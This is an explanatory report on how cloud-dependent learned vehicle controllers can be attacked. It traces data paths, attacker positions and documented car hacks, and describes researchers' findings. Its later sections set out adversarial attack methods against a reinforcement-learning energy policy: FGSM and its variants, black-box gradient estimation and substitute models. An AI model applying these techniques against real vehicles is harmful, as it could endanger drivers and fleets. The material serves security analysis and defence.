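# Cyber-attack exposure of learned vehicle controllers that depend on the cloud

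## How a vehicle's learned controller comes to depend on the cloud and on other vehicles

Modern road vehicles exchange data with their makers' servers and, less often, with one another. Much of this data is for maps, software updates and entertainment, but some of it affects how the vehicle moves or uses energy. Some of the functions that receive this data are learned controllers, which make decisions using a trained model, such as a neural network, instead of rules that an engineer wrote by hand. If a learned controller's inputs, outputs or model come from outside the vehicle, someone who interferes with the connection may be able to change what the vehicle does. The controller's exposure to cyber-attack depends on which data an outsider could reach and how the vehicle would respond to altered, forged, late or missing data.

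### The control loop and the learned policy

A vehicle controller senses, decides and acts in a repeating loop. In adaptive cruise control, for instance, a radar measures the gap to the car in front, software compares it with the gap the driver chose, and the motor or the brakes correct the difference. The loop repeats many times a second and has to keep up with the traffic, because a braking command that suited the gap two seconds ago may be wrong now.

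A vehicle's state is the set of numbers or images that describe it and its surroundings, and a policy is a function that maps a state to an action. Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy without writing it by hand. The training software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. Zhao, He and colleagues trained such a policy to charge an electric car at a house with solar panels (*Battery thermal-health jointly concerned charging scheduling for Solar PV penetrated Energy-Transportation Nexus*). The state includes the battery's charge level and voltage, and forecasts of household demand, solar output and electricity price. The action is a current, which can flow into the battery or back out to the grid. The reward falls as a weighted cost rises. That cost combines the electricity bill,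 battery wear, the owner's dissatisfaction with a half-full battery, swings in the load on the grid, and penalties for leaving the safe range of voltage and temperature.

The reward is used only in training. In operation, the policy receives a state and returns an action that depends only on that state. Given a false price forecast, Zhao and colleagues' policy would return a current that suits the false price. The same is true of policies trained in other ways. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, long relied on recordings of human driving and now also uses rewards and penalties in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

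### What the data cross on the way

Vehicle-to-cloud communication (V2C) connects a vehicle with remote servers, usually over the mobile network. Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) connects vehicles with each other, either directly by radio or through roadside equipment. Vehicles can share raw sensor data, processed perception results, or intentions such as a planned lane change, according to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications.

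On a V2C link, a measurement travels from a sensor over the in-vehicle network, the wiring and protocols that connect the car's many small computers, to the telematics unit, which is the vehicle's modem and its gateway to the outside. The mobile network then carries it to the back end, which consists of the servers, accounts and programming interfaces that a maker or operator uses to run its vehicles. The reply returns by the same route and ends at an actuator or, more often, at an onboard controller that commands one.

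A direct V2V message skips the mobile network and the back end, but the receiving car has to use a measurement from a sensor that its own maker may not have built or maintained. Many functions that carmakers advertise as cars informing each other use two V2C links instead, one from the sending car to the cloud and one from the cloud to the receiving car. CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company, describes "swarm data" as sensor recordings that cars send to the cloud, which makes them available to other cars. The difference matters to an analyst because in the two-link design, data from all the senders passes through a single back end before it reaches any receiver.

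### Five degrees of dependence

Carmakers connect a vehicle's controller to other vehicles and to the cloud for several reasons. Other cars' sensors can detect what a parked truck hides. Servers can run models too large for an affordable onboard computer. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) also point out in *Can the Cloud Drive?* that an onboard computer would sit idle while the car is parked. The resulting designs differ widely in how much of the control loop they leave in the car.

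| Degree of dependence | What arrives from outside during a trip | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the cloud, run on board | Nothing that the policy needs | Commercial |
| Remote policy sets a slow parameter | A setting or forecast, now and then | Commercial for charging and battery care |
| Remote tactical advice | A suggested manoeuvre | Research where a model gives the advice; commercial where people do |
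| Perception shared between vehicles | Warnings, stored road data or live sensor data | Warnings and stored data commercial; merging of live sensor data mainly research |
| Steering and speed computed remotely | A steady stream of motion commands | Commercial on factory grounds; research elsewhere |

A robotaxi is a familiar example of a vehicle that runs a policy trained on servers. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then distils them by training smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour within the limits of an onboard computer. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that the student model generates. Waymo (2026) still describes teacher-student training as its way of making good use of the computer in the car. Battery research also separates training from onboard use. Li, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Cloud-based health-conscious energy management of hybrid battery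 systems in electric vehicles*, trained an energy policy in the cloud on data from real driving, and Zhao and colleagues downloaded their finished charging policy to an onboard controller for laboratory tests. An attacker gains nothing against such a policy by disrupting the mobile connection during a trip, but could target the training data or the download.

The cloud can also supply parameters that change slowly. Mercedes-Benz says that when the driver of one of its electric cars sets a distant destination, servers calculate how much energy the route will take. The car combines the result with its own data, then adjusts its charging settings and brings the battery to the right temperature before a fast-charging stop. Such a forecast need not come from a learned model, but a similar service from Bosch, the parts supplier, does use one. Its cloud software applies machine learning to adjust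 how full a battery may get, and works out the charging curve, BEST Magazine reported. The first customer was the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, with a pilot fleet, according to VentureBeat. *A Physics Model-Guided Online Bayesian Framework for Energy Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on working delivery vans in which a server reset one engine-control parameter between trips, cutting fuel use by an average of 12.8% over 155 delivery trips. The method was statistical estimation, without reinforcement learning. Functions like these tolerate a poor connection well because the car can usually keep using the old value if an update fails to arrive.

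Tactical advice concerns the next few seconds of driving. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for situations such as a lane closed by roadworks. The car first holds back, based on its own small model, and sends camera images to a larger vision-language model in the cloud, which processes images and text together. The larger model returns a recommended manoeuvre, sometimes with a target speed, along with a confidence score and a period of validity. The car checks the recommendation, and its own controllers do any steering and braking. In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the version without the cloud stopped short of all ten lane closures and stayed there, while the version with selective cloud advice got past all ten. The cloud advice therefore helped where the small model alone failed,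 but the tests covered only one kind of obstacle, in simulation. Robotaxi firms already use people as advisers. At Waymo, staff answer questions from the car, which can reject their answers (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026).

Cars sold to ordinary buyers already share perception in a modest form. Volkswagen says its Travel Assist can keep a car in its lane with only one visible lane marking where swarm data from other cars are available. On a country road with no centre line, the car's position in the lane therefore depends partly on those data. Audi's *Swarm data improves car-to-X service “Local Hazard Information”* describes how cars estimate road grip from wheel slip and upload the result so that the cloud can warn drivers further back about ice. Mercedes-Benz says that a car that meets a long bump reports it through the cloud, and the cars behind set their dampers just before they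 reach it. Edmunds links this feature to the 2027 model-year S-Class.

All of these functions pass on a warning or a stored fact about the road. Researchers are also working on collaborative perception, a more ambitious function that merges sensor data from several vehicles into one picture of the scene. Vehicles can share raw data (early fusion), the intermediate features that a neural network computes from them (intermediate fusion) or finished lists of detected objects (late fusion). Hu and colleagues found that researchers still evaluate such systems mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and offline, so how the systems behave in open traffic is largely unknown.

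A distant computer drives the vehicle only in the last arrangement. At BMW's plant in Dingolfing, new cars travel more than a kilometre from the assembly halls to the finishing area with nobody inside, and BMW Group's *High-tech in production* describes this as series operation. Lidar sensors along the route, not those in the car, locate each vehicle and detect obstacles, according to BMW Group's *Automated driving in the factory*. Embotech, a Swiss company, supplies the software that steers, brakes and accelerates the cars, according to Greater Zurich Area's *BMW cars move through production without drivers thanks to Embotech*. BMW refers to an external movement planner, which may or may not be learned, so the factory shows only that remote driving works on closed ground with fixed sensors.

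Cloud control with learned perception is so far found only in the laboratory. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) had a small robot car stream its camera images to a server. On the server, one neural network detected signs, lights and vehicles, another found the lane, and a conventional controller used the results to set the car's forward speed and turning rate. The network connection was therefore part of the control loop. For public roads, the idea has only been modelled. In their model for New York City, Parsa and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for an immediate reaction and 300 milliseconds for slower decisions, but they accept the longer limit only if the car has an onboard system that can react by itself.

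### Integrity, authenticity, freshness and availability

A vehicle that acts on outside data relies on four properties of those data, and an attack breaks at least one of them.

Integrity means that the data arrive as the sender sent them. An attacker who changes the battery level that a delivery van reports to a remote policy breaks integrity, and the policy may then run the engine unnecessarily. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) simulated this case in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*. Authenticity means that the data come from the sender they name. If an attacker could pose as an Audi and report ice on a dry road, the cars behind would receive a false warning even if the report arrived intact. Data can have both properties and still be wrong, as when a genuine car with a faulty wheel-speed sensor sends an incorrect report.

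Data are fresh if they are recent enough to act on, which depends on how quickly the thing they describe changes. Mercedes keeps a reported bump on file for 14 days, which is reasonable because bumps don't move. Ma and colleagues' simulated car discards most cloud advice after 2 seconds and advice about changing lanes after 5. Freshness needs its own protection because an attacker can record a genuine message and resend it later, and the copy would pass a check that only confirms it is authentic and unaltered.

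Availability means that data and services are there when the vehicle needs them. Spooky (2026) reports in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that more than 100 robotaxis of Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at about the same time in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers inside for up to 90 minutes. Nobody had publicly explained the stoppage when that account appeared in early April. The incident shows what a fleet-wide loss of service looks like from the street, but it is not evidence of an attack or of a failed cloud connection.

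### Safety failures and security failures

The uncertainty over Wuhan relates to the distinction engineers draw between safety failures and security failures. In a safety failure, a fault or an unforeseen situation, such as a worn sensor, a programming error or a congested network, causes the system to do harm or come close to it. In a security failure, someone causes this deliberately. The two can look identical from outside. When Al Islam and El-Wakeel added 250 milliseconds of delay to their robot car's connection, it drove past stop signs, as it would have if an attacker or a crowded mobile cell had caused the delay.

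A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails and can often treat failures in separate vehicles as independent. Attacks need a different analysis because an attacker chooses the moment, repeats whatever worked, and may reach a whole fleet through one back end. A low rate of accidental faults is therefore weak evidence that a deliberate one is unlikely.

Safeguards against accidental faults can fail against deliberate attacks. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, lets the receiver detect bits flipped by radio noise. But an attacker who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, and preventing that takes a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a robotaxi that pulls over whenever it loses its connection copes well with an ordinary network fault, but anyone who can jam the connection can make it stop.

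## Trace the data path and find where an attacker can sit

An attacker who wants to influence a learned controller needs a place from which to read, alter, delay or insert data. To find those places, an analyst should draw the data path one function at a time, because a car's functions use different routes. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 cloud platforms per connected vehicle. A single box labelled "cloud" would therefore merge several systems that may have different operators and defences.

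### Drawing the path backwards

The data path is easiest to trace backward from the actuator. The analyst asks which component commands the actuator, what data that component uses and where those data came from, and continues until every branch ends in a physical measurement, a person's input or a trained model.

Suppose a remote policy decides how a hybrid delivery van divides the work between its engine and its battery. An onboard energy controller commands the engine using a power split it receives through the telematics unit. The back end sends that split after its inference server, the computer that runs the policy, calculates it. The policy's inputs are the van's speed, the battery's charge level and perhaps a route forecast. A small computer in the battery estimates the charge level from current and voltage, so this branch, traced back, ends at the current and voltage sensors.

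The analyst marks every hand-over, meaning each point where one component accepts data from another. In the van, the charge level passes from the battery's computer through the in-vehicle network, the telematics unit, the mobile network and the back end's public interface to the inference server. The power split returns by a similar route. For each hand-over, the analyst records what data pass, who operates the two components, how the receiver establishes that the data are genuine and recent, and what it does if nothing arrives. Gaps in these notes can reveal weaknesses. If nobody on the project can explain how the energy controller recognises an old power split, the controller may well be unable to do so.

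Each change of ownership along the data path is worth marking separately, because responsibility for security tends to become unclear there. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, divide the connected-vehicle system into in-vehicle parts, external parts, and parts belonging to makers and suppliers. The van's charge level crosses at least two of the boundaries between these groups before it reaches the policy.

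The drawing also includes connections outside the intended route. According to Wang, Ning and colleagues, the telematics unit typically also connects to phones over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and to the car's control computers over the CAN bus, a shared set of wires that carries short messages between those computers. The infotainment system, which runs audio, navigation and apps, has its own connections. It has no role in dividing power between engine and battery, but it belongs in the drawing if it can write to the network that carries the charge level. The training and update systems also belong there because they determine which policy is running.

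### Nine positions

Reading data breaks none of the four properties that a vehicle relies on (integrity, authenticity, freshness and availability), but it lets an attacker study recorded states and the policy's replies before preparing a false state that looks ordinary. The other three abilities can change the vehicle's behaviour directly. Positions along the path differ in which abilities they offer, how hard they are to reach, and how many vehicles one successful attack affects.

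| Position | What an attacker there can do | Access needed | Reach of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Alter or insert what the sensor measures, or blind it | Presence near the vehicle or road, or hands on the sensor | One vehicle, or all that pass an altered sign |
| In-vehicle network | Read traffic, insert measurements and commands, delay messages by flooding; alter them from a gateway | A device on the wiring, or control of a connected computer | Usually one vehicle |
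| Telematics unit | Read, alter, delay or insert data in both directions | Control of the unit's software, or its keys | One vehicle; a fleet if a remote flaw or a key is common to all |
| Radio and network path | With sound encryption: observe timing and volume, delay or block. Without it: everything | Radio equipment nearby, or a foothold at a network operator | Vehicles in the area, or an operator's customers |
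| Back-end interface | Read data and send requests within an account's rights, or beyond them if checks fail | Internet access, plus a login or a faulty permission check | One vehicle to a whole fleet |
| Inference server | Read states, alter inputs and outputs, delay replies, copy or replace the model | A break-in at the operator or its cloud provider, or an insider | Every vehicle that the server supplies |
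| Return path | Alter, delay, resend or insert commands after the policy has run | Control of the back end's command service, an unprotected link or the telematics unit | A fleet at the command service; one vehicle at its telematics unit |
| Update and training pipeline | Insert training data, alter the model or code before release | Access to data collection, a supplier, the build system or signing keys | Every vehicle that installs the result |
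| Another vehicle with valid credentials | Insert false data that pass authentication | Control of one genuine vehicle or its keys | Vehicles in radio range; more if a back end passes the data on |

**Sensor.** An attacker can change what a sensor records by changing the scene in front of it. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Protecting the data after capture would not have helped, because the camera had recorded the light correctly. A false satellite-navigation signal similarly corrupts the position calculated by the car's receiver. These attacks need no network access, and a vehicle is exposed to them whether its policy runs onboard or in the cloud. They matter for a remote policy because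 an onboard check that relies on the same camera will use the same misleading image.

In-vehicle networks such as the CAN bus usually trust every connected device by default, as Wang, Ning and colleagues point out. A device plugged into the diagnostic socket can therefore send messages that appear to come from the battery. It can also send messages that compete with genuine ones, or flood the bus so that other messages arrive late, but it cannot easily change a genuine message on a shared bus. Changing a message in transit generally requires a computer that sits between two parts of the network, such as the gateway. An attacker who needs physical access to the wiring must repeat the work for each car, unlike one who can reach a connected computer from the internet.

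**Telematics unit.** Every outgoing state and incoming command passes through this unit, so it is the most powerful position in a single car from which to attack a remote policy. Wang, Ning and colleagues attribute its exposure to its many communication protocols, its high-level access to the car, and mistakes in handling certificates, the files a device uses to prove its identity. An attacker who extracts a key from one unit gains access to only that car if each car has its own key, but to the whole fleet if the maker reused the key.

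**Radio and network path.** Someone with radio equipment near the car, or with access to the network operator's systems, can delay or block the car's traffic even when encryption stops them from reading or altering it. Al Islam and El-Wakeel's robot car missed stop signs after they added delay to its connection, so an attacker in either position could have caused the same failure just by delaying its traffic.

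**Back-end interface.** Owners' apps, employees' administration sites and business partners' software all send requests to the back end. The back end carries out any request it accepts as legitimate, so an attacker here doesn't need to intercept anything. Wang, Ning and colleagues found phone apps that tied control commands only to the vehicle identification number, which is a poor secret because it can often be read through the windscreen. The same mistake on an interface that receives data from vehicles could let an attacker submit false states for another car.

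**Inference server.** The policy needs its input as plain numbers or images, so an attacker on this server can read them however they were protected in transit. They could also change the inputs after all earlier checks, change the outputs, replace the model for every vehicle at once, or target a single car. An attacker who copies the model could use it to mount a white-box attack, which relies on knowledge of the model's internal weights, from another position.

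**Return path.** Commands travel back to the vehicle through much of the same equipment, but they may be protected differently. A maker might verify the identity of each car that uploads a state but let the car accept anything that arrives over the open connection. An attacker who alters the van's power split on the way back doesn't need to understand the neural network, because they change its output directly.

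An attacker can sit in the **update and training pipeline**. Gupta and Passerone separate attacks on a vision system's data and model from attacks on its input during operation. The first kind includes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training set. Attackers can also exploit ordinary software components. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports on scans of widely used open-source driving software for coding weaknesses and for third-party components with known flaws. Anything an attacker inserts at this stage reaches each vehicle through a legitimate update and stays there after the attacker has gone.

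**Another vehicle with valid credentials** can send a false report, either on purpose or because of a faulty sensor, and the report will pass authentication either way. An attacker may need only their own car and control over what it sends. If a back end redistributes reports, the false one could reach vehicles well beyond radio range.

### Why an encrypted link leaves both ends exposed

Vehicle makers commonly protect the connection between the telematics unit and the server with Transport Layer Security, which also secures web pages. The server, and ideally the vehicle too, proves its identity with a certificate. The two then agree on temporary keys, which they use to encrypt each message and detect changes to it. Anyone on the mobile network between them sees only when messages pass and how large they are.

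Encryption protects a message only between the telematics unit and the server. If an attacker has already put a false charge level on the van's internal network, the unit encrypts it as it would the true value. The server can verify that the value came unaltered from the telematics unit, but not that it came from the battery. An attacker who controls the unit also controls its keys and can produce as many correctly encrypted messages as they like.

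Many cloud back ends decrypt data at an entry gateway, then pass it internally, sometimes through a queue and a database, to the inference server that runs the policy. Each internal hop needs its own protection. Encrypting the connection also doesn't stop an attacker who has logged in with an employee's account.

Link encryption therefore stops an attacker from reading or altering data on the radio and network path, in both directions, but does little at the other positions. It cannot prevent delay anywhere. Authenticating messages from the battery's own computer to the inference server would protect more of the path inside the vehicle, although it could not correct a false measurement.

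### What the counts of flaws cover

The table describes the positions an attacker could reach. Evidence about which ones people have actually reached comes from databases of reported flaws, organised attempts to break into cars, and individual cases.

*Mapping the landscape of software vulnerabilities in connected vehicles* (Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues, *Software Quality Journal*, 12 September 2026) classifies 413 automotive software flaws by the software affected, severity and the stage of development at which each flaw arose. The records came from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public register of software flaws, for January 2022 to September 2024, and were cross-checked against other security sources. External applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%, according to Öz (2026), in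 *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. Most flaws arose during coding, and design was the next largest source.

The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a shift in where flaws are found, from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it. The share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade, Basu said in a statement quoted by gHale (2026) in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*. Some of that increase could have come from sorting the records differently, so the researchers also applied the method of the earlier study, which covered 2010 to 2019, to the newer records. The share of flaws in external software still rose, Öz reports, which makes the direction of the change fairly convincing. Cars' own software may not have become safer, because its share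 of flaws can fall even while the number of flaws in it grows.

About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, but a rating describes how bad exploitation could be, not whether it has happened. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Basu told Öz that not every reported flaw is remotely exploitable or leads to driving controls, and the study cannot establish what share of cars an attacker could hack. A public database could well undercount the back-end flaws that matter most to a remote policy, because a maker that repairs its own server may never publish an entry.

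The exact percentages deserve little weight either. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) relates nearly 67% of the flaws in another count to the vehicle's on-board chip systems. Totals vary just as much. *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities surge 105%, PCA says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that PCA Cyber Security, a firm with a commercial interest in the subject, counted 265 new automotive flaws in the first quarter of 2026, 105% more than a year earlier. That implies about 129 in early 2025. In the Gothenburg and Chalmers review, the average was fewer than 40 a quarter over a period that ended only months before that, so the two counts almost certainly include different things.

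The same review is also relevant to the update pipeline. Its researchers ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects that serve automotive software or its development. They found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their own code. Some projects shared libraries, so one flaw could affect several systems. Nordqvist cautions that a vulnerable library in a public project does not prove that any particular car contains an exploitable version of it.

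### Flaws that people reproduced on real cars

Wang, Ning and colleagues have stronger evidence of exploitability, because their set includes only flaws that someone made work on a real vehicle. They organised eight competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, with 48 vehicle models from 19 manufacturers. Each team first examined a car to which it had legitimate access, without technical documentation. It then had to repeat its attack on a second car of the same model without any legitimate access. The competitions and separate submissions from researchers produced 890 reports, of which the organisers confirmed 649 as distinct and exploitable.

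The cloud platform accounted for 245 of these flaws (37.8%) and the infotainment system for about 208 (32.0%). Phone apps had about 66, in-vehicle and other networks 31, and telematics units about 28. Most of the techniques were ordinary. Faulty authorisation made up 236 cases, including 135 in which an attacker could reach something that should have been restricted and 75 caused by weak passwords. The organisers also confirmed eight replay flaws, in which an attacker resends a recorded message, and two flaws that allowed a forged upgrade, one in a control computer and one in a telematics unit.

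These numbers are more relevant to some parts of the table than others. They show that outsiders have reached the in-vehicle network, the telematics unit and, most often, the back-end interface on many models. They include no sensor flaws, but the study concentrated on software, so this is no reason to trust sensors. The "cloud platform" category covers everything from account pages to update services, so there is no separate figure for servers that run a learned policy. Competitors looking for bounties may also favour targets they already know how to attack, such as web services.

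### From the Jeep to the back end

In the best-known case of remote access to driving functions, in 2015, security researchers broke into the infotainment system of a Jeep Cherokee, moved from there into other systems in the car, and took control of its steering, brakes and accelerator. Öz recounts that Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software update. The Jeep had no remote policy. The attack worked because a connected component with no driving role could reach components that controlled the driving, so the infotainment system belongs in the analyst's drawing. In 2026, Basu's main advice to makers was still to strictly separate infotainment from the driving systems.

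More recent cases started in the back end. On 11 June 2024, security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues found flaws in Kia's systems. Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that an attacker who knew only a car's licence plate could take remote control of key functions in about 30 seconds. According to SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers*, the flaws were in the owners' web portal and app, and the functions included tracking the car, unlocking it, starting its engine and viewing its cameras. The attacker could also become a second user of the car without the owner's knowledge. Kia fixed the flaws before the researchers published, and SC Media knew of no malicious use.

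In the Kia case, any car with the necessary hardware was vulnerable, whether or not its owner had an active subscription. An analyst drawing the data path therefore cannot leave out a connection just because the customer has stopped paying for the service that uses it.

In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service, that gave them access to all connected vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* reports that an attacker could remotely start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a car, and retrieve a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. They got in through an administration site meant only for employees, according to SecurityWeek's *Subaru Starlink Vulnerability Exposed Cars to Remote Hacking*. The flaw was weak authentication of employee accounts, which Subaru fixed within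 24 hours of the report, according to Security Affairs' *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars*. The attack reached so many cars because it used an employee's access rights, and an owner's account would normally open only one car.

Volkswagen's leak, which became public in December 2024, came from a cloud service that collected data from cars on the road. The service had left information on about 800,000 electric cars accessible for months. *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* (Delaryd, 2026) lists exact positions and owners' e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and home addresses among the exposed data. Ethical hackers found the leak after a tip from a whistleblower, and Volkswagen reportedly closed it before anyone misused the data. The leak exposed private data that cars had sent to the cloud, with no reported ability to send anything to a car.

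### Access to locks is not access to steering

The Kia and Subaru attacks could help a thief or a stalker, and both reached far more cars than the Jeep researchers worked on. But neither gave control of steering, brakes or acceleration on the road. Remote starting comes closest to a driving function, and carmakers offer it as a convenience for parked cars. The Jeep researchers did control driving functions, but only after crossing from one system inside the car to another. Calling all three "remote hacking" hides this difference, so an analyst should record for each case what the attacker could read, which commands they could send, and whether any of those commands affected a moving vehicle.

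Much of the difference comes from which remote commands the makers had chosen to offer. An attacker who takes over a back-end account can send any command that account can, and for Kia and Subaru those were mostly commands to work the locks and lights, locate the car and start it. The commands were valid and came from the makers' own servers, so encryption and server certificates did not block them.

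A remote policy adds to the commands a back end can send, such as a power split, a target speed or a suggested manoeuvre. An authorisation flaw like Subaru's could expose these commands too, and the attacker would not have to break through from the infotainment system to the vehicle's controls, as the Jeep researchers did. How far the vehicle then departed from safe behaviour would depend on what its onboard controller accepted.

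## Measure what altered data do to a remote policy

An attacker with access to the data path still has to alter the data in a way that changes the vehicle's behaviour. To measure how hard that is, an analyst can feed a policy false data in simulation and compare the vehicle's fuel use, battery charge or collisions with those of an undisturbed run. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in 2020 for a delivery van whose policy ran in the cloud. Newer work has superseded parts of this early study, but the van is simple enough that the effect of a false value can be traced through to fuel use.

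### A delivery van that sends seven numbers

An electric motor alone drives the van's wheels. The combustion engine can only recharge the battery, through a generator, to extend the range. A short trip needs no fuel. On a longer one, the van should burn as little as it can and return with about 10% of its charge. The engine therefore starts only when the battery's state of charge (SOC) drops below a reference value:

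SOC_ref = 100% × (1 − 0.9 × d / L)

In this rule, d is the distance driven so far and L is the expected length of the trip, adjusted for the energy it takes. A cap keeps the reference at or below 60% so the engine stays off on very short trips.

Suppose the van has driven 30 miles and its battery is at 40%. If L is 50 miles, the reference is 46%, and the engine runs because the charge is below it. If L is 40 miles, the reference is 32.5% and the engine stays off, even though the battery and the road are the same.

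The remote policy's only task is to adjust L during the trip. The van sends the server seven numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1: the time since departure, the distance driven, the charge level, the fuel used, two position coordinates and the current L. The policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each of five actions: lowering L by 10 or 5 miles, leaving it unchanged, or raising it by 5 or 10 miles. The server picks the action with the highest estimate and sends the new L to the van. In the example above, a single decision can therefore lower L from 50 to 40 and switch the engine off.

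During training, the reward fell with engine running time, and it fell 60 times as fast with time spent below 10% battery charge. An attacker might want to waste fuel or drain the battery.

### From a gradient to a false state

The attacker in the study sits between the van and the server and replaces the true state with a similar one that makes the network select a different action. To find this state, the attacker first converts the network's five estimates into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the highest estimate the highest probability. The loss J is the negative logarithm of the probability of the action selected for the true state, so raising J lowers that probability.

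The gradient g lists how fast J rises with each input. For a small change δ to the state s:

J(s + δ) ≈ J(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇δ₇

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first used on images, lets each input move by at most ε. The sum is then largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction that raises J:

δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ)

One gradient calculation gives the whole perturbation. Two variants spend a comparable budget differently. The L1 variant limits the sum of the seven changes to 7ε, and does best by putting all of it on the input with the steepest gradient. The L2 variant limits the geometric length of the change to √7 × ε, and does best by moving the inputs in proportion to their gradients. With ε = 0.02, the budgets look like this:

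| Method | Change to the seven inputs | Predicted rise in J |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Each moves by 0.02 | 0.02 × sum of the gradient's entries, ignoring signs |
| L2 variant | All move in proportion to the gradient, with total length 0.053 | 0.053 × length of the gradient |
| L1 variant | One moves by 0.14 and six stay as they were | 0.14 × largest entry, ignoring signs |

In this approximation, for any gradient, the L1 variant raises J at least as much as the L2 variant does, and the L2 variant at least as much as FGSM. But a concentrated change is easier to spot. If a scaled charge level of 1 means a full battery, FGSM would report a true 40% as 38% or 42%, while the L1 variant could report it as 26% or 54%.

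These methods only push the network away from the action it would otherwise output. They don't control which action replaces it, and the replacement may be nearly as good.

### Attacks without the model's weights

The gradient calculation above is a white-box attack. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, which estimates the gradient without the network's weights. The attacker raises one input by 0.0001 and queries the policy for its estimates, then lowers the same input by 0.0001 from its original value and queries again. The difference in J, divided by 0.0002, approximates the gradient for that input. With seven inputs, this takes 14 queries per state. The attack was almost as damaging as the white-box one.

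This attack needs few queries because the state is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and would need over 300,000 queries. The attacker also needs to see the network's five numerical estimates. If the server returned only the new L, a nudge of 0.0001 would almost never change the reply, so the attacker would learn almost nothing. Operators can therefore make this attack harder by keeping the estimates on the server and limiting how many states one van may submit.

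An attacker who cannot query the policy can attack a substitute and send the resulting false states to the real policy. One test used a deep Q-network with different weights as the substitute, and another used a network with a different structure and learning algorithm. False states that worked on these substitutes usually harmed the real policy more than random noise did, but less than white-box attacks. They were more effective when the substitute more closely resembled the real policy.

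The attacker needed the policy's training simulation to train these substitutes, but recorded traffic can replace it. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked a learned controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. They trained an imitation of the controller using only its past inputs and actions, then used the imitation's gradients to alter the controller's inputs. The attack worked but needed larger changes than a white-box attack. An eavesdropper on a remote policy would collect the same kind of record, so states are worth encrypting even if nobody considers them private.

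### What happened on 52 delivery trips

Wang, Li and colleagues replayed 52 recorded delivery trips in a vehicle simulation. Their training simulation also used 52 trips by the same van, each 38 to 57 miles long. These appear to be the same trips, in which case the policy was tested on trips it had already seen in training.

They compared the attacks with two kinds of random noise. One changed every input by ε, up or down at random, and the other drew each change uniformly from between −ε and ε. The first is the fairer comparison because it changes every input by exactly as much as FGSM and differs only in direction. All three gradient methods lowered the policy's average score much further than noise with the same ε, and the L1 variant was usually the most effective, as the approximation predicts. Tests with random sensor noise would therefore have badly underestimated the possible damage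 from a deliberate attack.

On a 40-mile trip that otherwise needed no fuel, the van burned 2.65 litres under the L2 attack with ε = 0.05. On a 50-mile trip, the policy should have raised L towards the end so that the engine would protect the battery, but under FGSM with ε = 0.02 it lowered L and the battery ran down. These two trips are illustrations and do not give typical values. The scores are averages over all 52 trips, and the attacks do not necessarily harm every trip.

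Counting the decisions an attack changes is a poor substitute for measuring its physical effects. In Broda-Milian and colleagues' simulation, the undisturbed controller cut a building's electricity use to 88% of what it would have been without the controller. Simple gradient attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions, but consumption rose only to between 91% and 93% of that baseline because most of the new actions were close to the old ones. An attack that chose the worst action at every step raised consumption to 327% of the baseline, but it had to falsify temperatures by several degrees.

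### Does the attacker need a small perturbation?

The limit ε comes from image recognition, where it keeps changes to a picture too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at the van's seven numbers, so the limit matters only if some check would catch a large change. If the server doesn't check the numbers, an attacker who can falsify the charge level by 2 points can just as easily falsify it by 40.

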